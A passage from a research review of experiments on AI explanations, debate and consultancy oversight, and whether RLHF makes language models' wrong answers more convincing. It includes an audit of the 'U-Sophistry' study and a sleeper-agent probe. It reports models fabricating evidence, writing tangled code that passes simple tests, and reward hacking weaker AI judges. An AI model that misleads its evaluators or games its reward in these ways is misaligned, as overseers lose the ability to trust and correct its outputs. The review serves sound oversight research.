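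Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Such a small gain could be due to chance or to seeing the questions a second time. Hong and Roth write that explanations consistently improved people's predictions, but accuracy stayed the same or fell on two of the seven types of related question.

Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. They could mislead when they contained a plausible detail unrelated to the model's next answer. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the model would also call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

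Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy when they judge whether a model's answer is right, rather than predict what it will be. In an experiment with visual pattern puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that seeing an AI's answer made people more accurate, while adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. People corrected the AI's wrong answers least often when they saw a language model's explanation and most often when they saw the AI's probabilities, but these differences were not significant.

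## What happens when a model is told to argue for a wrong answer?

A language model can give a convincing explanation of a wrong answer for three reasons. It may have made an honest mistake and explained the wrong answer as fluently as it would a correct one. Someone may have told it to defend an answer, right or wrong. Or its training may have rewarded persuasion, so it tries to persuade without being asked. GPT-5.1's errors about used cars were honest mistakes, and the dispute about RLHF concerns training.

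Instructions are the easiest of the three to study, because researchers can choose which answers are wrong and how many. But an argument that a model is told to write may differ from one it gives for an answer it reached by itself.

### False labels with reasons attached

For *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people. About half the participants judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's feedback on each and could then revise the rating. Some saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason. About half of the feedback was wrong.

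Danry and colleagues used GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, to write the explanations. They gave it a statement followed by "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", had it complete the sentence, and then removed irrelevant or repetitive results. They call the wrong explanations deceptive, but they did not tell GPT-3 to deceive. The prompt already contained the verdict, and GPT-3 may have been unable to detect when that verdict was wrong. Kim and colleagues obtained their wrong explanations in much the same way.

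The table shows average ratings after the feedback, calculated from the regression coefficients in the paper.

| | Correct label | Correct label and reason | Wrong label | Wrong label and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False trivia | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| True trivia | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

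The wrong labels misled people more than the reasons added to them. Compared with a correct label, a wrong one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding a reason to the wrong label moved both ratings another quarter of a point in the wrong direction. People on average still leaned towards disbelieving the false headlines, but they had also come to disbelieve the true ones.

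Danry and colleagues report larger effects for the reasons, 0.32 points on false headlines (p = 0.009) and 0.72 on true ones (p = 0.0001). These figures are based on how much reasons widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong feedback. The gap grew by 0.32 points on false headlines and 0.40 on true ones, and the reported 0.72 is the sum of the two. Part of the widening came from correct explanations, which made people slightly more accurate, so the figures don't isolate the effect of wrong explanations.

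On trivia questions, adding reasons to a wrong label had no significant effect beyond that of the label alone. The researchers suggest that people care less about trivia and so more easily accept a label without reasons.

They also conclude that deceptive explanations persuade better than honest ones, because the deceptive ones changed ratings by 0.29 points more on false headlines and 0.40 more on true ones. They had not preregistered this comparison, and it is biased towards deceptive explanations because people already rated false headlines at about 2 or lower before any feedback. An honest explanation could therefore lower the rating by a point at most, while a deceptive one could raise it by three.

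### Reasons that do not support the verdict

Some of GPT-3's explanations were logically invalid, meaning they would not have established the verdict even if they had been true. For example, GPT-3 supported the false headline that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize by writing that he had been honoured for research into HIV. Average belief in a false headline was 2.58 after a valid wrong explanation and 2.35 after an invalid one. Danry and colleagues report an effect of 0.35 (p = 0.02), which also includes a small difference in the opposite direction among correct explanations. Validity made no significant difference to belief in true headlines.

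The finding fits earlier evidence that people notice some contradictions, but it depends on 11 false headlines. The explanations arguing for the wrong answer were valid for four headlines and invalid for seven, including one claiming that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay. Differences in how believable the headlines were could account for some of the effect. The regression table also reports a sample of all 11,780 headline ratings, although the researchers say they analysed only those from people who saw explanations.

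The conference version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), gives the same estimates for headlines but describes the study as having 589 participants and 11,780 ratings. Its results section omits trivia, where reasons had made no significant difference. It also corrects a sentence in the 2024 paper that said invalid explanations increased belief in false headlines, even though the coefficient was negative. In both versions, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more easily misled by a deceptive explanation of it.

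### One adviser or two

Danry's participants could not question the AI. In a set-up called consultancy, a judge can question an adviser before choosing between two answers. The adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in a similar position to the judge. Consultancy is usually compared with debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers.

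*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested both set-ups with 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the advisers had read. Advisers could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The advisers were people in some sessions and GPT-4 in others, but the judges were always human.

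*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the one it rated most likely to persuade. The study tested both humans and language models as judges.

| Advisers | Judges | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
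| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges in Khan's experiment were more accurate with an adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time than with no adviser. Verified quotations from the story probably explain much of this, since the judges had not read it and could learn about it only from the adviser. Language-model judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments. They were most accurate with quotations alone, so the arguments seem to have led them toward wrong answers.

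Michael and colleagues found that in consultancies with human advisers, 52% of judges' mistakes came from failing to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Only 8% came from being persuaded by rhetoric or style. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, because the judges who erred mostly lacked evidence to check the answer against. When two advisers argue for opposing answers, the dishonest adviser's opponent has a reason to produce the missing passage.

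*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy across the tasks, but all the judges were language models. On the image questions, the judges did worse with a consultant than on their own. A consultant who is wrong half the time is less useful to a judge who can already see everything the consultant sees. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the same advantage for debate on claims about COVID-19, where human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate.

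### More persuasive advisers

In Michael's experiment, human advisers defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4, a weaker persuader, did so 13% of the time. The 88% in the table is based on the assumption that human advisers argued for the right answer in exactly half of the sessions.

| Adviser | Correct acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
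| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.77 | 0.24 |
| People | about 88% | 40% | 1.43 | −0.46 |

The gaps in false acceptance and c are each about three standard errors, while the difference in d′ is smaller than its standard error. Judges were much more willing to believe the human advisers than GPT-4, but there is no clear sign that they were worse at telling honest human advisers from dishonest ones. GPT-4 quoted less new evidence and often repeated quotations, which may have made judges doubt it even when it was right.

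Khan and colleagues varied persuasiveness more systematically, by changing the model and the number of arguments to choose from. The accuracy of the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, fell as consultants won more often. Selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. The researchers suggest that models already argue well for correct answers after RLHF, which leaves more room to improve their arguments for incorrect ones.

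Some of the decline follows from arithmetic. A consultant who convinces the judge every time leaves the judge with 50% accuracy, because half of the assigned answers are wrong. More generally, if w is the share of cases the consultant wins, and w is at least 50%, then

judge accuracy ≤ 150% − w

At a win rate of 80%, accuracy cannot exceed 70%. Khan's fitted trend lines include an added point at a win rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. Accuracy can also fall without any loss of discrimination, as in the invented example where the AI was right half the time.

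In debates, more persuasive models made the judge more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped them more when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues found a similar but weaker trend, mainly on tasks where the judge could not see the source text. Neither experiment tested the trend with human judges.

Language models can also persuade people without hidden texts or verified quotations. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had models steer quiz takers towards right or wrong answers for real stakes. The models could be more persuasive than people who had an incentive to persuade. Someone checking answers also needs to know whether a model argues as well for wrong answers as for right ones.

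*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models were equally persuasive for truth and falsehood when people had little confidence in their initial answer. Models were less persuasive when arguing for a wrong answer only when people were already confident in the right one. People gave 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so about 12% of all initial answers were both confident and right. Arguing for the truth gave models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders, and the researchers suggest that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive.

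### Are arguments written to order more convincing than honest mistakes?

No experiment has shown people both kinds of explanation for the same wrong answer. But their effects can be roughly compared across studies in which some people saw a wrong answer alone and others saw it with an explanation. The table gives each effect in standard deviations. For Danry and colleagues, this is the change in rating divided by the residual standard deviation of their regression. For the other studies, it is the difference between the z-values of the false acceptance rates with and without an explanation.

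| Task | Where the wrong explanation came from | Shift towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines (Danry) | GPT-3 completed a sentence that began with the wrong verdict | 0.22 |
| Trivia (Danry) | The same | −0.01 on false statements, 0.14 on true ones |
| Factual questions (Kim) | GPT-4o explained why the wrong answer was correct | 0.17, or 0.26 with sources |
| Exam problems (Palod) | DeepSeek V3 explained R1's own mistakes | 0.10 |
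| Used cars (Mishra) | GPT-5.1 explained its own mistakes | 0.06 |
| Exam problems (Palod) | R1's reasoning trace | about 0 |

The largest shifts come from explanations written to support a verdict that researchers had chosen, and the smallest from models explaining their own mistakes. This pattern could be due to chance, since the 95% margin of error is roughly 0.16 for the cars and 0.35 for the exam problems. The models and tasks also differ, and Danry's participants had already given a rating before they saw the AI's feedback, which may have made them less likely to change their minds.

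This table excludes the consultancy experiments because no judge saw the assigned answer without the argument. Their false acceptance rates, 13% and 40%, are also not comparable with the 83% in Kim's experiment, because consultancy judges can ask questions and know that the adviser may be lying, whereas Kim's participants had no such warning.

A model told to argue for a wrong answer could mislead people more or less than a model that is simply mistaken. It can leave out whatever counts against the answer, while a mistaken model may include the fact that exposes the error, as ChatGPT sometimes did in Si's experiment. But training for honesty may make models bad at arguing for answers that are wrong. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when told to argue for the wrong answer, and had to adjust the prompts to reduce this.

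A model's own mistakes also tend to involve different questions. Kenton and colleagues assigned wrong answers to consultants, and judges were less accurate on the subset that the consultant model also gave when asked directly than on the full set. The instructions were the same, so they cannot explain the difference. Kenton and colleagues suggest that these questions were harder, though a model may also argue better for a mistake it would make. If human judges respond in the same way, experiments with assigned answers will understate how often people accept a model's real errors.

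Experiments that tell a model to deceive can show whether it is able to mislead people and whether a safeguard such as a second adviser helps, but not how often it misleads people unasked. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which human raters cannot tell true answers from false ones and training rewards whatever sounds true. Selecting the most persuasive of 16 arguments, as Khan did, comes closer to such training but does not change the model. To find out whether RLHF makes a model argue this way without being told to, researchers need to train a model with RLHF and test it on people before and after.

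## Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes models more persuasive even when nobody intends it to. The researchers trained small language models with RLHF and had people judge their outputs from before and after the training. People's acceptance of wrong outputs rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, while the models became hardly any better at their tasks. The researchers call this "U-Sophistry", or unintended sophistry.

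In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious faults in the training code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). They do not dispute that the outputs misled people, but they do dispute that ordinary RLHF would have produced such outputs.

### Three kinds of reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three ways of scoring an answer. True correctness is whether the answer is right. Human judgment is whether a person with limited time thinks it is right. The training reward is the score that RLHF directly increases, and it usually comes from a reward model.

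A reward model learns from human judgments, so it can learn people's weaknesses. For example, if people tend to approve of confident answers, the reward model gives those answers high scores, and the language model learns to write them. People then approve of more of the language model's answers, even if no more of them are right.

RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing only if whatever earns a high reward in training also convinces people. In many earlier cases of reward hacking, it did not. One summarising system, for example, learned to score well on an automatic measure by writing barely readable text. A language model is also never trained on the judgments of the people who will later evaluate it, so a habit it learns from the reward model may not convince them.

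### How the researchers trained the models

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages that Khan's debate experiment also used. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or very roughly 3,750 words. The researchers kept two of the four answer options, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an option and write an argument for it.

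They started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and trained it to imitate 531 answers and arguments from Michael's debate experiment. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments in Khan's experiment. The general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' responses to their prompt and pick the better one.

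For the programming task, they trained DeepSeek-Coder, also with 7 billion parameters, on problems from a collection called APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. The researchers had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem. They chose two because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

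This substitute's correlation with human judgment was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between one person's judgment and another's. True correctness correlated with human judgment at only 0.49. Still, the reward itself used no human ratings, so the programming experiment only simulated RLHF.

### How they tested people

The researchers hired 45 people to evaluate the reading answers and 20 to evaluate the programs, then dropped those who did badly or carelessly in training, including some who simply agreed with the model. That left 35 people for the reading answers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 students with Python experience for the programs. The remaining evaluators were probably harder to mislead than average.

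Evaluators on the reading task saw the question, both options, the model's answer and argument, and the passage. They had three minutes to decide. Reading the whole passage at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes, so they could only look for the relevant parts. Evaluators on the programming task had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. All evaluators earned more for correct decisions, and none knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. An evaluator accepted an output if they were more than 50% confident that it was correct, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

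The researchers measured the false acceptance rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The reading task had only one wrong option per question, so the model had chosen the same wrong answer both times. Since only the argument differed, the comparison shows how much more convincing the arguments had become.

| | False acceptance before RLHF | False acceptance after RLHF | All evaluation errors before | All evaluation errors after |
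|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted 50% to 62% more of the wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward model, they were wrong more often than chance.

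The reading results are unlikely to be due to chance. For each comparison, the researchers used 250 questions and chose most of them so that half had wrong outputs both before and after training. This suggests that each false acceptance rate is based on about 100 questions, which gives each increase a standard error of about 7 points. If one treats every judgment as independent, the reading increases are about 3.5 standard errors and the programming increase is about 2.7.

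Evaluation errors became more frequent for most evaluators: 71% with the task-specific reward model (p = 0.003), 76% with the general one (p = 0.003) and 90% on programming (p = 0.049). The programming result is the least certain because it is based on ten students.

### Did people become worse judges?

When people see an explanation from a language model, they usually accept more answers of both kinds, while their ability to tell right from wrong stays about the same. The published figures suggest that RLHF had a different effect. An evaluation error means either accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one, which makes it possible to work out how many outputs were both wrong and accepted:

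wrong and accepted = (approval + evaluation errors − correctness) ÷ 2

All four quantities are shares of all outputs, and approval is the share that people accepted. The remaining approved outputs were right. The table applies the formula to the changes after RLHF, in percentage points.

| | Approval | Evaluation errors | Wrong and accepted | Right and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | +15.6 | +10.8 | −4.8 |
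| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | +7.4 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Programming | +14.3 | +14.4 | +14.4 | about 0 |

The calculation for the general reward model uses a 1.8-point fall in correctness. That figure for the experiment comes from *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of reinforcement learning. The calculation assumes no change for the other two rows because Wen and colleagues write that correctness barely increased. If correctness rose by 2 points, 1 point would move from the "wrong and accepted" column to the "right and accepted" column.

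After RLHF, evaluators accepted many more wrong outputs, but about as many right ones as before, or fewer. If they had only become more willing to accept outputs, they would have accepted more right ones too. They seem to have become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

The effect was also large. False acceptance shifted by about 0.6 standard deviations on reading and 0.5 on programming. In the experiments by Danry, Kim, Palod and Mishra and their colleagues, adding an explanation to a wrong answer shifted acceptance by at most 0.26. But those experiments compared an explanation with none, while everyone evaluating the reading task saw an argument. The starting model's arguments were often poor, and a poor argument may make people reject an answer they would have accepted without one.

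### Effort, and training on the truth

Carelessness does not explain the results. On the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. On the reading task, people used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. They therefore did not decide more quickly, but the times are weak evidence about effort because nobody could have taken longer. On the effort account, people kept checking, but each check was less likely to expose an error.

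To test whether reinforcement learning makes outputs more misleading whatever the reward, the researchers trained control models on true correctness and had people evaluate their outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. The people evaluating programs also became better at matching their confidence to the facts.

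The control is less informative for the reading task. It rewarded the model only for choosing the right option, regardless of the argument. Evaluators found the resulting arguments unconvincing and often answered "unsure", which counted as rejection. This shows that reinforcement learning does not make arguments persuasive by itself, but not whether flaws in the reward models were to blame. Any reward for good arguments might also make the arguments for wrong answers more convincing.

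### How the outputs misled people

The researchers looked through evaluators' comments to see what had convinced them. On the reading task, the model invented evidence even before RLHF, but much of it was irrelevant or made no sense. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more believable. One question was about what would happen if funds went to open-access journals, which are free to read. The model defended the wrong answer with apparent quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

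The model also became better at picking real sentences that seemed to support a wrong answer. In one story, beings called Belphins are robots, but the model called them an alien race both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, it quoted a passage that an evaluator noticed did not rule out robots. After RLHF, it quoted different passages, and the evaluator accepted the answer. Because the quotations were real, looking them up in the story would not have exposed this kind of error.

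Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself, for example by defending one option and then the other. After RLHF, it did this less, and its faulty reasoning about causes became harder to spot. Si's participants had often caught errors by noticing such contradictions, so RLHF seems to have removed a useful warning sign without removing the errors.

On the programming task, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote before RLHF was applied, but after RLHF they could pass all three to five. In one case, the program from before RLHF passed 58% of the tests in the collection and the one from after RLHF passed only 33%. The first program was laid out clearly enough for the evaluator to see that it had missed a condition. The second was too tangled to follow, so the evaluator wrote three tests, and the program passed them all.

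After RLHF, the wrong programs had more complex structures and fewer helper functions, the small named parts that make code easier to read. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict people's tests and exploit them. A simpler explanation is that people write simple tests, and training on the two simplest tests favours programs that work on simple inputs.

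Apart from the measurements of code structure, this evidence consists of selected examples. They show ways the outputs misled people, but not how often each occurred.

### Did the models know that they were wrong?

A model can learn to write convincing arguments without being able to tell which answers are right. The results therefore don't imply that the model knows the truth and argues against it, although the word "sophistry" suggests this.

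Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had used such a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a certain trigger. The probe identified that model's flawed code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993. On the models trained with RLHF, it did little better than guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that a method that detects deliberately induced deception may not detect misleading behaviour that arises unintentionally.

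The probe could also have failed because a small model that cannot solve a programming problem may have no internal sign that its program is wrong. A sleeper agent, by contrast, has to detect the trigger before it writes flawed code, which leaves a trace in its internal activity.

### What the audit found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's audit began as an attempt to extend the experiment to feedback from AI systems. They first reran the published code for the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original experiment, the training reward rose and correctness fell slightly. But the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The model supplied with the code already answered B in 88.5% of cases before RLHF, which the original researchers had not known.

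A model that always picks the same letter will be right about half the time if the right answers are split evenly between A and B. Its accuracy can't rise much, however persuasive its arguments become. This fits the original result, in which accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues then found a likely reason. The code cut each story off after at most 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o both versions of each story and had it check whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. It classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened stories. A model that got every answerable question right and guessed on the others would score only about 56%. GPT-4o may have misclassified some questions, and the test was strict because partial clues did not count, but even a fairly large error would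 leave most questions unanswerable.

The reward model had even less information during reinforcement learning. It received the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but none of the story. It could distinguish real quotations from invented ones, and right answers from wrong ones, only by how plausible they sounded. The task-specific reward model did not receive the stories during its training on people's verdicts either.

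A table in the original paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs and leaves out the story, so the audit slightly overstates when it says the paper never mentions these features. But the paper does not explain the omission or say that the code shortened the stories, and it describes the training as a standard RLHF pipeline.

These faults matter because a model can normally get more reward either by giving more right answers or by making its answers more convincing. Here the model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so making answers more convincing was almost the only way to increase the reward.

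### Training with the full stories

The researchers repeated the training with a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which can process much longer texts. They gave the full stories to both the model and the reward model. They also rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering, rather than answering first and justifying the answer afterwards, as in the original. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories and a reward model that was given none of the story text.

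| | Story shown to the model | Story shown to the reward model | Accuracy during RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answer first | Beginning only | None | Fell slightly, from about 52% to about 50% |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Beginning only | None | Stayed close to chance |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Full | Full | Rose above 70% |

The audit reports two sets of accuracy figures for training with the full stories, a rise from 49% to 72% and a rise from 36% to 70%. The lower starting figure may reflect responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer, a problem early in training. Either way, RLHF made the model much more accurate, and its reward rose too. In the original result, reward had risen while the model got worse at the task.

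This is good evidence that the original finding on accuracy depended on the set-up, but weaker evidence about the cause. The new prompts also described a check that marks quotations as genuine or unverified, as in Khan's experiment, and instructed the reward model not to trust unverified ones. Such a check would reduce the reward for invented evidence, whatever the length of the story.

Chandna and colleagues write that the reward hacking was entirely due to the missing information. But the run with the shortened stories lacked the same information and showed no reward hacking by their own definition, under which the reward rises and accuracy falls. Something about the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to stop the fall in accuracy. They did not test the two separately. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and the average full story was too long for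 Llama 2.

Wen and colleagues also used a narrower definition than the usual one. They claimed only that approval rose without a matching rise in correctness. If accuracy on the shortened stories stayed flat and close to chance while the reward rose, that result would still be compatible with unintended sophistry.

Nobody showed the retrained models' outputs to people, so it is unclear whether the arguments for wrong answers became more or less convincing. Even at 72% accuracy, 28% of the answers are wrong.

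Chandna and colleagues argue that a model must broadly succeed in hacking the reward model before it can do the same to people. This is reasonable if the claim is that RLHF raises approval but not correctness. But RLHF could also make a model both more accurate and more convincing when it is wrong, which their experiment could not detect.

### The programming result

The audit casts less doubt on the programming result. The study's code shortened the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit might encourage dense, hard-to-read code, and a model given only part of the problem may write more complicated code to cover possibilities it can't rule out. Both effects would help explain the tangled programs.

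Even so, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect on programming. This is a judgment, since they did not retrain the programming model. The model saw the whole problem in about two thirds of cases, and the original paper openly described the flaw in the reward.

That flaw limits how far the result applies. A developer who has 34 tests for a problem would not normally reward a program for passing two. The experiment is more relevant to cases where nobody has a full set of tests and developers have to rely on a quick human check.

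### The original researchers' reply

The original researchers answered the criticism in a statement first released with the audit. They accept that the reward models were flawed but say this was by design, because they wanted to study what happens when supervision is poor. They did not intend the model to mislead people, and had not told it to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, giving a model a reward it can exploit does not make the resulting behaviour intentional.

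They also defend the set-up as realistic, because people with little time can't check a long article for every answer, and a reward model that never sees the story stands in for such people. Earlier studies, including Michael's and Khan's, also used judges who could not read the whole story. They defend shortening the stories on the grounds that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power of the largest developers.

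The comparison with the earlier studies is only partly convincing because judges in those studies had verified quotations and, in debates, an opposing adviser, while the reward model had neither. Its position resembles that of a person judging an argument about a story without any access to the story, which is harder than having three minutes to look through it.

Whether the sophistry was unintended depends partly on the definition. It was unintended in the sense that nobody asked the model to mislead people. However, Wen and colleagues distinguished their study from earlier ones by stressing that the behaviour arose from standard, innocuous practices. If the flaws in the reward were deliberate, the experiment is closer to those earlier studies than the paper suggests.

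### Supervisors who cannot check, and models that cannot know

The two main faults affect the experiment's relevance differently. People worry about RLHF because future models may give answers that their supervisors can't check, and a reward model without the story is an extreme example of such a supervisor. Using one is a poor match for how developers train models on reading questions today, but a reasonable match for how they might have to train models on questions that nobody can verify.

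The fear is that a model that could give the right answer will learn to give a convincing wrong one if that brings as much or more reward. Shortening the story doesn't test this, because a model that has seen less than a tenth of the story usually can't know the right answer. Training it shows what happens when a model has to answer without knowing and is rewarded for sounding right, but not whether RLHF would lead a capable model away from the truth.

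Chatbots do get questions that they can't answer, and a good one would say so. The model in this experiment had to pick one of the two options and defend it, so the result is a warning about rewarding confident answers to questions beyond a model's knowledge.

The audit does not undermine the human results. On the reading task, people accepted the same wrong answers far more often when the arguments came from the model after RLHF. Those arguments had earned high scores from a reward model that did not have the story, and they also misled people who could consult it, though only for three minutes. Faults in the training code can't explain this away, because they affect how the arguments were produced, not how people responded to them.

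The experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. *The Policy Cliff*, which appeared before the audit, cites the experiment as evidence of a "performance illusion" in standard RLHF pipelines, but the training for the reading task was not standard. The size of the effect is also in doubt, since both faults would tend to exaggerate it.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems that learned from their users' reactions. Other training experiments suggest the same danger, including one in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), where RLHF increased both misleading language and evaluators' satisfaction.

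### A later experiment without these faults

Nobody appears to have repeated the human part of the experiment with corrected training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the closest later test, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They replaced human feedback with an AI judge's verdicts, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct. The reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in the answer's favour.

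This set-up avoids both main faults because the judge saw the whole problem and the written solution, and the model could find right answers. The model's accuracy reached 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for true correctness. The model started out slightly less accurate than the judge, which solved about 67% of the problems itself, but soon overtook it.

With the judge's votes as the reward, accuracy rose to 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to whether the answers were right, so the model was increasingly convincing the judge to accept wrong answers. A still weaker judge led to faster reward hacking. Training the model to criticise solutions as well as write them, and showing the criticism to the judge, reduced the problem.

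A model that can solve a problem may therefore still drift towards convincing wrong answers if its judge is weaker. The result also suggests that both sides of the dispute could be partly right, since training on approval from a fallible judge can make a model more accurate at first, as in the audit, and more misleading later. The reward rises in both stages, so a developer without the right answers could not easily tell when the first had ended.

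The judge, however, was a language model whose parameters never changed, and it may have had weaknesses that people don't share. In early runs with the added criticism, for example, longer criticisms persuaded it almost every time, until the researchers limited their length. People might have noticed errors that the judge missed, or missed others that it caught. The experiment shows that a capable model can learn to make a weaker AI judge accept wrong answers, but it included no human evaluators.

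## Is there other evidence that training on approval rewards convincing errors?

Wen and colleagues tested the whole process, from training on approval to people's judgments of the results, but faults in their training code make it hard to know how widely the result applies. Other researchers have tested parts of the process, either whether raters reward style when the content is wrong or whether training teaches a model to exploit this. There is also a mathematical argument that problems will arise when raters see only part of what a model did.

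### Do raters notice confident errors?

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. Another group gave each text an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize refusals more than factual errors.

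In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers looked for factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The last column of the table shows the crowdworkers' figure divided by the researchers', on the assumption that every error the crowdworkers reported was real.

| Tone | Texts with factual errors, according to the researchers | The same, according to crowdworkers | Most that crowdworkers can have caught |
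|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% | 57% |
| Normal | 20.3% | 4.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 24.6% | 2.2% | 9% |

Crowdworkers missed most of the errors in ordinary text and nearly all of them in authoritative text. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers' percentages correspond to only about 6, 12 and 14 faulty texts, and because the researchers knew what they were testing. Cautious texts were also shorter and made fewer factual claims, so they may have contained different kinds of errors.

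The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of texts, and median pay was above £13 an hour, which implies they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. Under the effort account, people with so little time and no reward for catching errors would often judge by tone instead of checking facts. The finding also fits Park's experiment, in which confident wording made people less likely to report flaws.

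Texts that sounded more assertive also received higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), so training on such scores could make a model more assertive. Hosking and colleagues saw a possible example in Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF and wrote more assertively than the other models at the same level of quality. They call the evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

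### Do raters prefer agreement to the truth?

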